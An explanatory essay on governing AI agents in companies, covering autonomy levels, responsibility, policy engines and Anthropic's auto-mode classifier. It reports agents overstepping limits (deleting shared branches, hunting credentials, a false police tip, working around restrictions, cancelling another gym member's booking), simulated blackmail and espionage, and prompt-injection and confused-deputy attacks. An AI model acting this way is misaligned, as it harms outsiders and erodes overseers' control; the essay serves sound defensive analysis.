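# Guard rails, platform oversight and shared commitments for agentic AI in companies

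## What agentic AI is and how it fails inside a company

Agentic AI refers to artificial intelligence systems, usually called agents, that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools, with limited direct supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can search a database, run a program, send an email or pay an invoice, then check the result and go on to the next step. Companies use agents for programming, customer service, purchasing and record-keeping. Agents are useful because they can act, but this also means that their errors can do damage before a person has reviewed them, while a chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until someone acts on it.

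The difference between agents and other AI systems is one of degree. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues define how agentic a system is by how far it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". A system is more agentic if its goals are harder and more varied, its environment is more complex, it copes better with the unexpected, and it can run longer without a person stepping in. They distinguish this from consciousness and self-motivation, and the agents they have in mind work towards goals that people set.

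### The parts of an agent, and one purchase

Suppose an office manager asks the company's AI purchasing agent to order twelve desk chairs for at most $250 each, delivered by the end of the month.

The core of the agent is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model works under standing instructions that the company wrote in advance (buy only from approved suppliers, stay under the department's budget), along with the manager's request. The agent's memory holds a record of the current task and perhaps notes from earlier ones, such as a supplier's late delivery in the spring. The model uses all this to produce a plan: check the storeroom, collect quotes, compare them, place an order, file the paperwork.

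The model cannot do any of these things by itself. To check the storeroom, it writes a short piece of structured text that names a tool (the inventory database) and the query to run. Ordinary software around the model runs the query and returns the result as more text. The model reads the result and writes the next request, and this repeats until the task ends. Protocols, which are shared message formats, let the agent use tools that other companies built or communicate with a supplier's sales agent. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, lists planning, tools and protocols as the features that set agents apart from other AI systems.

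The purchasing agent's action-space is the set of actions it has both the permission and the technical means to take. It can read the inventory, request quotes and place orders up to a certain sum. If the company instructs the agent never to pay a new supplier, the agent loses the permission but still has the means to pay. Removing the payment tool takes away both. This difference matters in the real cases below.

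Autonomy is how far an agent decides for itself when and how to act, which is separate from its action-space. An agent that could spend a million dollars but must ask before every order has a large action-space and little autonomy. One that reorders printer paper without asking has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. A company can make an agent safer by shrinking what it can do, which removes functions, or by making it ask more often, which takes up people's time.

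Singapore's government built a scale of autonomy into its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, guidance for companies that the country's digital ministry announced on January 22, 2026, in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The scale has four levels, each named for what remains for the person to do:

- "Agent proposes, human operates": the purchasing agent drafts the order and the office manager places it.
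- "Agent and human collaborate": the two share the work, and the manager can change the plan or take over along the way.
- "Agent operates, human approves": the agent does the work but stops for consent at important points, for instance before it pays.
- "Agent operates, human observes": the agent buys the chairs, and the manager watches or reads the log afterwards.

### Who stands around the agent

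Shavit and colleagues name three main parties. The model developer trains the model, which shapes its general abilities and behavior. The deployer builds and runs the system around the model, writes the standing instructions and connects the tools. The user starts a particular task. In the chair example, the deployer is the company and the user is its office manager, so "the company" often stands for both.

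Many deployers build little themselves. They rent a model through its developer's interface or switch on an agent in business software they already pay for. A platform is a service for building, running or connecting many agents. It shares part of the deployer's role because it sets which tools are available and what the default settings are. Outsiders include the chair suppliers, other customers and anyone else whose records or money the agent can reach. They never agreed to deal with an agent and may not know they are doing so.

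Lawyers and governments divide the responsible parties slightly differently. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the Singapore framework calls for organisations to assign responsibilities to developers, deployers, operators and end users. Each party's share of responsibility can also depend on the setting. Shavit and colleagues compare a diagnostic agent in a hospital, where more responsibility may fall on the doctor who uses it, with the same agent sold as a consumer app, where more may fall on the app's maker.

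In Shavit and colleagues' main example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have kept control of spending, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Since any of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues conclude that at least one person or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, because otherwise nobody has a reason to take these precautions.

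### Four causes of a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a useful list of reasons an agent might do something dangerous, based partly on a log of incidents inside the company. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Claude Code is its programming agent. The post describes a feature in which a second model vets the agent's actions.

Most of the logged examples involve overeagerness, where the agent works towards what the user asked for but goes further than the user would have allowed. Claude deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. In another case, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Overeagerness is hard to spot because each step looks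 like competent problem-solving. A purchasing agent might similarly split an order in two so that each half falls below the sum that needs a signature.

In an honest mistake, the agent misunderstands what its action will affect. It might take a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's work for its own. In practice, such mistakes are hard to distinguish from overeagerness. Anthropic classes the deleted branches as overeagerness, but its description mentions a misinterpreted instruction, so a reader could as easily call that a mistake. In a similar case, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to a colleague.

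Prompt injection requires an attacker to plant instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a file. The agent then follows them instead of the user's. For example, a quote from a chair supplier could contain hidden instructions to send the payment to a new bank account. Agents are vulnerable to this because, as described above, instructions and data both reach the model as text.

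The last kind of failure is a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic writes that it does not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it. The evidence comes from simulations. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe cases in which a model acts against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human co-worker. In the company's earlier simulations, models engaged in blackmail and corporate espionage, and it has since reported substantial progress against the blackmail.

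Real incidents have so far looked more like recklessness in pursuit of the task. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. The company called the actions misaligned, but found that the models were always trying to solve the exercise and never tried to hide the evidence. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but it is still concerning that Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions even after researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real.

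As Anthropic points out, the cause of a dangerous action hardly matters for a check that blocks it, since a deletion would do the same damage whatever the cause, but it matters a lot for prevention. A deployer can reduce mistakes by labelling its test systems clearly, and can keep an agent that reads outside documents from using the payment tool. It can do very little about a goal that arose in training, which only the developer can change.

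### How small errors add up

None of these causes has to be common to be a problem, because agents take so many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent, then the chance of finishing *n* steps without a single error is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. At 99.5% reliability a 20-step task comes out clean about 90% of the time. A 200-step task does so about 37% of the time:

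0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that averages one error every 200 steps will make at least one error in nearly two-thirds of its 200-step tasks. To complete 99% of them without error, it would have to average no more than about one error every 20,000 steps.

The formula simplifies real work. Errors are not independent, since a request misread at the start can spoil everything that follows, and many errors do no harm. Agents also notice and repair some of their own errors. If an agent repaired nine in ten, the rate of lasting errors would fall to 0.05% per step, and the agent would finish the 200-step task without a lasting error about 90% of the time. But an agent can repair an error only where the step can be undone. The purchasing agent can easily correct a draft order, but it may be unable to recover a payment that has left the bank. Much therefore depends on which irreversible actions the action-space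 contains and whether anything can stop the agent from taking them.

### The false police tip and other website incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes actions Claude took on real websites and servers that no one had intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the cybersecurity exercises.

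In the best-known case, an AI model sent police a false tip about a murder. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an automated test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police tip form, which Claude filled in and sent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the tip read, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

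The tip ended up in spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, more than eleven weeks later. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Claude's instructions ruled out buying things, signing up for or logging into accounts, giving personal details and sending anything that could cause damage. However, nobody had told it not to submit forms. A list of forbidden actions does not cover what its writer failed to think of. In this test the list was the main safeguard, because the agent had live internet access and could submit forms. Monitoring did not make up for the omission in time. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

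In other incidents, Claude went around an existing limit, such as the access token, the fee or the restrictions on the web-reading tool. Anthropic calls this pattern "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot finish a task as given, and says the pattern accounts for most of the cases. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Anthropic thinks that clearer targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, but adds that ambiguous tasks come up every day in ordinary use.

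In this case, Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user. No other company knows more about how Claude behaves, yet Anthropic's instructions still had a gap. An ordinary business that connects Claude to its purchasing system starts with less knowledge of the model and, very often, less monitoring.

### The gym-booking case

The other case involved a private user, so it reveals little about corporate controls, but a company's agent could easily meet the same situation. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report about an Australian named Andrew. In August 2026 he asked an agent to book gym classes for him through OpenClaw, software that connects a model to tools so that it can act. Within minutes the agent had found a way to book classes several weeks ahead, well beyond what the gym meant to allow. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether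 the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by removing the person in first place from the list.

Andrew had asked a question. Under Anthropic's rules for vetting its coding agent, a similar question, "can we fix this?", does not give the agent authority to act. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security agency, noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. ASD (2026) presented the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets the objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

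A later experiment suggests that this was not a one-off. The company Aikido Security built an imitation of the booking site with the same weaknesses and set Claude Opus 4.6 to work on it through OpenClaw. According to ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026), the agent got past the booking limit in nine runs out of ten, and in two it went on to cancel another member's confirmed booking. Ten runs of one model on a deliberately vulnerable site cannot establish how often this happens in the real world. But because the agent harmed another member in only some runs, a company that tries an agent once or twice before using it could miss the more serious behaviour.

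Two limits were missing and one was too weak. The gym's server did not check whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it, and nothing on Andrew's side made the agent stop for approval before an action that affected somebody else. The booking window existed, but in Aikido's imitation only the web page enforced it, so it did not restrict an agent that sent requests straight to the server. ASD accordingly advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve what they do, and advises businesses that run online services to expect agents to find their flaws quickly.

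As with the plane ticket, several parties could have prevented the harm. The model's developer could have trained it to stop and ask, OpenClaw could have shipped with an approval step for cancellations, Andrew could have given the agent less freedom, and the gym could have fixed its server. Each had some reason to leave the job to the others, and the person who lost a place in the class had no say. Who should set the limits on what agents may do, and what would make those limits effective?

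## The case for limits set by the company that uses the agent

One option is for the deployer, the company that uses the agent, to set its limits. An order for $9,000 worth of chairs is routine for a hotel chain but alarming for a dental practice. Unlike the model's developer, the deployer knows whether such an order is normal for its business. Shavit and colleagues note that a deployer who tailors a system to one use often knows more about the field than the developer or even the user.

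The company also controls the agent's access. A purchasing agent cannot pay an invoice until somebody gives it a login to the payment system, and that person could instead give it a login with fewer permissions. Such a limit works whatever causes the agent to misbehave. The company cannot count on the developer to make the limit unnecessary. Shavit and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers could not guarantee how a model would behave once others built on it, and Anthropic's trouble with its own models in 2026 suggests that they still cannot.

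Finally, the company answers for the result. The current version of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), keeps accountability for an agent's actions with the organisation that deploys it and the people who oversee it. A company that stands to lose money has a reason to spend on prevention. The weak point in the case is that this reason is weaker when the loss falls on an outsider, such as the gym member who lost a place in the class.

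### OpenAI's seven practices

In a white paper of December 2023, Shavit and colleagues made an early attempt to turn this idea into a programme. They proposed seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, and raised doubts about each. Most of the work falls to the deployer, though the developer and the user have a share.

Under the programme, the deployer or user should first find out whether an agent can do the job reliably before using it. One early deployer, building an agent to troubleshoot problems on Amazon's cloud service, tested its information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately. But an agent can pass each of these tests and still fail to combine the steps, and real work produces events that nobody thought to test. Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to the real ones.

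The deployer should limit what the agent can do and require a person's approval for the most consequential actions. It can ban some actions altogether, or make the agent stop after a set time until a person renews its permission. Someone who has to approve many requests in a short time may start approving them without checking. Less obviously, an agent might get around a ban by emailing a person and persuading them to take the forbidden action.

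The developer is mainly responsible for an agent's default behaviour. Users never state all their preferences, so the model needs sensible assumptions to fill the gaps, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money". It should also favour the least disruptive action and ask when unsure. However, too many questions make an agent tiresome. Some models that had learned a user's beliefs also pandered to them.

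Legibility means that the user can see what the agent did and why. The deployer can provide a log of the agent's actions and the model's written reasoning. A log slows the agent down much less than requiring approval does, but people read it after the agent has acted, so it suits reversible actions. The written reasoning is less dependable than it looks, because models do not always rely on what they write down. It can also run to thousands of words per action.

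Few people will read all that, so Shavit and colleagues also propose automatic monitoring, in which a second AI system reviews the first. Using the same model for both jobs may double the computing bill. A smaller model costs less but may miss more, and competition on price pushes deployers towards it. A hidden instruction that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor when it reads the same text.

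For attributability, each running agent would carry an identifier that traces back to an accountable user, at least where money or private data is at stake. Criminals would have strong reason to forge the identifier, and a universal scheme could be used for surveillance.

The last practice is interruptibility, the ability to switch the agent off at any time. This can be difficult when the agent is partway through a task. If an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and its user stops it after two invitations, two people will expect a meeting that may never happen. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a notice to the two invitees, but the fallback for a long and complicated task might itself require an agent.

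"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" acknowledges that its seven practices would not be enough. None of them covers protecting agents from attackers who hijack them, although the paper predicts that this will be a significant challenge. Governments have since given that problem much of their attention.

### From practices to duties

Singapore's IMDA revised its January framework after feedback from more than 60 companies and published version 1.5 on May 20, 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* appeared the same month. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber-security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Both documents are guidance, not law, but they are specific enough for an auditor to check a company against them.

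A company should first decide whether the task suits an agent, since some tasks are better left to ordinary software that follows fixed steps. IMDA separates the factors that make an error worse, such as access to sensitive data or the power to change records, from those that make it more likely, such as complex tasks and exposure to outside websites. The May revision added system complexity and the use of agents from other companies, because a customer may have little view of how a supplier's agent works.

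Dayos, a business software company, sorts requests to its internal IT desk in this way. It scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The scheme seems sensible, though it is doubtful that access requests are fully reversible, as Dayos classifies them, because someone may read sensitive information before their access is revoked.

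Once a company has chosen the task, both documents call for least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its current task needs. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. It also prefers that companies remove a tool rather than tell the agent not to use it, and the false police tip illustrates the reason for this.

A person must also be accountable for each agent. IMDA recommends that every agent have its own verifiable identity, which a central system issues and tracks, and that the company tie this identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. This is too loose, because a supervising agent cannot be held accountable and a department can easily leave it unclear who is to blame. PwC Singapore does better with its report-drafting agents. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use, while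 other teams handle risk advice, design and the review of drafts.

The company should require a person's approval for irreversible acts, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders. The six agencies insist that the people who design or run the system, never the agent, decide which acts need approval. IMDA advises that the system refuse the act by default when no approver is available. IMDA also wants companies to track how often reviewers reject requests and how long they take, since a reviewer who never rejects any may have stopped reading them.

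Both documents recommend a gradual roll-out. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began in October 2025 by giving coding agents only to its own staff, only on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It used that phase to build central logging and a controlled route to approved tools. It has since begun to extend the agents to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

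Companies need to protect logs from the agents themselves. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an employee asks an agent that installs software patches to also "clean up the firewall logs". The employee has no authority to order this, but the agent has broad rights to change files, so it deletes the logs. The agencies advise companies to deny agents write access to logs and to hold every deletion request until a person has reviewed it. They also want a way to interrupt a running task and to restore an earlier version of an agent that has begun to behave unpredictably.

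### How one weak tool could approve a payment

The agencies' procurement scenario shows how these measures depend on one another. A company sets up an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and thereby gains the power to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies list their countermeasures separately, but the countermeasures closely match the steps of the attack.

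| What happens | What would break the chain |
|---|---|
| To save trouble, the company gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. | Least privilege: the agent can read contracts and draft payments, but cannot change a contract or release money. |
| The company checks these permissions only once, at launch. | A new check on every request, and credentials that expire when the job ends. |
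| An attacker takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent. | A list of approved tools and versions, which the company verifies regularly. |
| The attacker sends requests that the agent carries out with its own, greater rights. | A check on who is asking and what that party has the right to do. |
| The agent alters contracts and approves payments, and no alert goes off. | A person's approval for high-impact actions, and alerts for unusual behaviour. |
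| Other agents trust the purchasing agent's output. | Authentication between agents, and controls on what one agent hands to another. |
| The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays discovery. | Independent monitoring, and records of which tools the agent used. |

Security specialists call the fourth step a "confused deputy" problem. The attacker has no right to approve a payment, but the agent does, and anyone who phrases a request convincingly can get the agent to use that right for them. Stale permissions make this easier. If the software checks only at start-up whether the agent may use the payment system, the agent keeps its access even after the task has changed or an attacker has begun sending it instructions.

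The measures are not equally strong. A new check on each request does nothing if the rule behind it is too generous, because the agent has permission to pay and passes every time. Human approval can also fail. If the attacker changes the bank details in a supplier's contract and then requests a payment to the new account, a careful manager who compares the payment with the contract will find that they match. The manager can catch the fraud only by checking against a record that the agent cannot alter. Keeping contract changes and payments apart is therefore probably the most effective single measure, and it would limit the damage even if the company never noticed the break-in.

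The scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies do not estimate how often such attacks succeed. But each weakness in it is familiar from ordinary computer security, and an attacker needs only one compromised tool to exploit them all.

### Models as insider risks

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat a model as they treat any powerful insider. Engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings the way they can trace a fault in traditional software to a particular piece of code. Companies nevertheless give models access to sensitive data and let them take critical actions. Nadella argued that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, but he did not claim that models are malicious.

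From this he concludes that the controls must sit outside the model. He traces the idea to a 1970s security principle that software should be unable to bypass or alter the controls on its own access. Using one model to check another helps but is not enough, because it can produce "nested black boxes", in which one opaque system monitors another. A company should therefore assume from the start that the model is compromised, keep tamper-proof evidence of what it does, and make sure an authorised person can always stop it mid-task. He also says that a model provider's assurances do not relieve the company of responsibility.

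Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, a blog post about that appearance, illustrates it with a brilliant analyst whose bank still does not let them sign for the treasury account. Ability and authority are separate, and companies have long kept registers of who may approve what. Even if a purchasing agent compares quotes better than any employee, that does not entitle it to make payments.

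Microsoft has a commercial interest in Nadella's argument because it sells the kind of control he recommends, including an identity service for agents. The argument does not depend on his motives, but the comparison with employees has limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that rules made for people do not always carry over to agents. According to IMDA, one reason is that most login systems are built for a single individual with fixed permissions, whereas an agent may act for several people with different rights, or create further agents to do parts of its work. A model also cannot be dismissed or prosecuted as an employee can. The comparison is therefore a good reason to limit agents' access, but it gives little reason to think that a company's existing staff controls will work for agents unchanged.

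### Do companies set these limits?

The main objection is that many companies do not do any of this well. The best-known evidence is Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 3,235 senior managers in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Only 21% said their company had a mature model for governing agents. Yet 74% expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, compared with 23% at the time, according to Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents but only a few have mature*. In a separate article on the survey, Deloitte says the other companies typically lack clear boundaries between what an agent may decide and what needs approval, real-time monitoring, and full records of agents' actions.

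In Singapore the share with mature governance was even lower, at 14%, according to Tech Edition's *Deloitte report highlights rapid growth of agentic and physical AI in Singapore*. This figure is not evidence for or against Singapore's framework, because Deloitte finished its survey months before the framework appeared.

The survey's respondents were directly involved in their companies' AI projects and judged their own governance, which may have made them generous. However, a company with decent but unfinished controls would not count as "mature". The survey is also more than a year old. It shows that most companies did not think they were ready, but it does not show that four in five had no limits at all.

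Defenders of the deployer's role can reply that many companies have made up for weak governance by giving agents little to do. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports on a study of 500 large companies by the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS. Almost 60% said that their most advanced agents performed simple, rule-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. A company is not being reckless if it cannot supervise an agent well but lets it do little more than sort incoming invoices. Deloitte found that the companies succeeding with agents tended to start with lower-risk uses and build up governance before expanding, although this does not prove that caution caused their success.

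Even if a company neglects its controls, an outsider would not necessarily set them better. An outsider could force the company to adopt a spending limit, but would still have to ask it what a normal order looks like.

I find both replies persuasive about where the limits should sit, but neither explains why a careless company would change. Shavit and colleagues describe how competition can make matters worse. If a software company believes its rival is releasing features faster by using coding agents without supervision, it may do the same for fear of losing customers. Every company then ends up with less secure code, even if each would have preferred to go slower. Better guidance does not remove that pressure, because the companies in this example already know what they ought to do.

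### Why the agencies advise low-risk tasks only

In their introduction, the six agencies go beyond recommending controls and advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They reason that the risks compound as an agent gains authority, because excessive access, unexpected behaviour and unclear responsibility interact in ways that are hard to predict or contain. The tools for measuring those risks are also immature. Test results can shift with small changes in wording and capture only part of what happens in real use, so a company may be unable to tell whether its controls work. Until methods and standards improve, the agencies want companies to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

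They do not consistently advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks. Their conclusion recommends "beginning with" such tasks, which implies moving on to others later, and they give detailed advice on approvals for high-impact actions, which a strictly low-risk agent would never take. They also acknowledge that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence. The advice to stay with low-risk tasks is best read as a starting point for companies that have not yet shown they can control anything riskier.

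IMDA's framework describes Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run the monthly payroll, a task IMDA calls high stakes. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, what expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer in total. Names, salaries and bank details stay inside a protected area of the hardware, and the agent sees only reference codes. The hardware blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. These controls are far stricter than most, but the cap on total transfers leaves a margin above base salaries, so it would not catch a modest overpayment on its own.

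Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, has taken more of a risk. It runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all of its functions, and gives the system access to as much information as possible so that it can coordinate between teams. This is hard to reconcile with least privilege. IMDA still presents the company as an example of good practice for setting stricter limits on its public-facing agent, whose incoming messages employees vet by hand.

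The savings help explain why companies take such steps. Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. But the companies supplied these accounts themselves, and they included no error rates that would let an outsider judge whether the controls are good enough. IMDA leaves that judgement to each company, which must decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The six agencies doubt that companies can yet measure that risk. If they are right, a company that lets an agent handle its payroll is relying on its own estimate of a risk that nobody knows how to test properly.

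## The case for automated checks on each action

An AI agent can break a company's limits even when they are written into its instructions. Those instructions are only part of the text the model processes, and nothing stops the agent if other text influences the model more. Supporters of automated checks therefore want software outside the model to test each action just before the agent carries it out, and to block any action that breaks the limits.

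There is fairly strong evidence that giving an agent written rules is not enough to make it follow them. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) put rules into the instructions of agents doing simulated airline, in-car and medical-records work. They counted the tasks in which an agent broke a rule that software could have checked. The share ranged from 20% to 52% on ordinary tasks, and reached 78% when the simulated users were trying to make the agent misbehave. On the airline tasks, replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 cut the share from 52% to 20%. Both models are now old, and current ones presumably do better. But a lower error rate does not assure an airline that its agent cannot refund a flight the passenger has already taken.

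People also cannot read everything an agent does. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even an attentive reviewer who sees a request to send an email may not know what the agent read an hour earlier.

Least privilege leaves a gap too. A purchasing agent has to read supplier contracts and send email. If it emails one supplier's confidential prices to another, it uses only permissions it should have. Reading the contract and sending an email are each harmless alone, so a check that looks at one step at a time will allow both.

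### Policy engines and rules about the path

A policy engine is software outside the model that tests each proposed action against fixed rules. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe a general form for such rules that takes the agent's earlier steps into account. They treat each rule *j* as a function:

π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose, its owner and its risk class.
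- P_i is its path so far, meaning every step up to step *i* with the data that went in and came out.
- s* is the action it proposes to take next.
- Σ is the state of the organisation, a shared record of relevant facts about all its agents.

The result is the probability that the action would break the rule, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). The same inputs must give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce any decision.

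Ordinary access control is a special case of this function that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1. An instruction in the agent's prompt doesn't fit the formula, because it makes a bad action less likely but doesn't test or block any action.

Suppose the purchasing agent reads a public catalogue and a confidential contract, then proposes an email to a rival supplier. The company labels its data's sensitivity from 0 to 5, and the contract is a 4. One of Kaptein and colleagues' rules applies whenever an action sends data outside the company. It divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the top of the scale, so the email scores 4/5, or 0.8. If the agent had proposed the same email before opening the contract, it would have scored 0. A stricter company could score any outside email as 1 once the agent has read confidential data. Neither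 version checks the email's content, so both will sometimes stop a harmless message.

The engine can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, the number of steps, and whether a person has given approval, so it does not have to reread the whole path each time.

Enforcing some rules also requires the shared record. A bank may have to keep its advisers, who know about pending deals, apart from its traders. If an advisory agent that has read about a deal passes a task to a trading agent, each may be acting within its own permissions. Only a record that covers both agents can show that information about the deal has passed between them.

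An action may score above zero on several rules, so the engine combines the scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If the email scores 0.8 on the data rule and 0.1 on a rule against very long tasks, the total is 1 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82. The engine compares this with thresholds the company has set. Below the lowest threshold, the action goes ahead. Above the highest, the engine blocks it and ends the task. In between, the engine pauses the task and may send the agent a hint or ask a person for approval. If the person approves, the approval becomes part of the path, so a rule that requires approval will let the action through. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose a similar system in which a decision can carry obligations such as an approval or an audit record.

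A company could avoid all violations by blocking every action, but then its agents would do no work. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define the goal as getting the most useful work from all the agents together while keeping the expected number of violations within a fixed limit.

The total is a true probability only if each rule's score is itself a probability and the rules are independent of each other. Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, is building an engine on this design, but its scores so far indicate how serious a concern is, not how likely a violation is. Converting them to probabilities would require a large set of agent records in which people had marked the real violations, and no such set exists yet. The total can also be misleadingly high, because ten rules that each return 0.1 combine to give 0.65, and two rules that measure nearly the same thing count one danger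 twice. But most of the rules that companies need have yes-or-no answers. For those rules, the formula reduces to blocking any action that breaks one, so this problem does not arise.

Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments, but in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built and tested FORGE, an engine that enforces path-dependent rules. FORGE records which messages, files and tool results could have influenced each action. One of its rules denies an action that sends something outside if the action depends on both untrusted material and sensitive data. Dependence carries over from step to step, so a summary of a secret file counts as secret too.

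In one test, an agent had to summarise an outside document that contained a planted instruction to email top-secret merger plans to an attacker. When the only protection was a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With the rule in force, it never sent them and still completed an ordinary summary task every time. Five trials with one small model can't establish how often written instructions fail. But the rule works the same way whatever the model does, as long as FORGE has recorded the dependencies correctly and the company has labelled its files.

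### Auto mode: a second model as the check

With a policy engine, someone has to turn each rule into code. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code instead uses a second model, the classifier, to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

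Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, sets out a fixed order in which the first match decides:

1. Claude Code applies the rules that the user or company has written to allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It sets aside very broad permissions, such as one to run any command, because they would let the riskiest actions skip the classifier.
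2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, with a few exceptions. A programmer can usually reverse such edits.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most commands, web requests and the use of outside tools.

The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons in writing before deciding. According to Anthropic, adding the second stage cuts false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

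The classifier checks each action against rules written in ordinary prose, which Anthropic ranks by strength. Some rules block an action even if the user asks for it. Others allow it if a listed exception applies or the user clearly requests it. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but "force-push this branch" does. The company can add its own rules and name the websites, storage and code repositories that it trusts. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the repositories already connected to it.

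Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and Claude's proposed and earlier actions, apart from simple lookups. The classifier doesn't receive Claude's explanations, because Claude might persuade it that an action is safe or that the user has already approved it. It doesn't receive the results of Claude's tools either, since a web page or file could contain instructions meant to mislead it. If a page tells Claude to send passwords to an unknown address and Claude tries to do so, the classifier can block the action without having read the page, because the user never asked Claude to send them.

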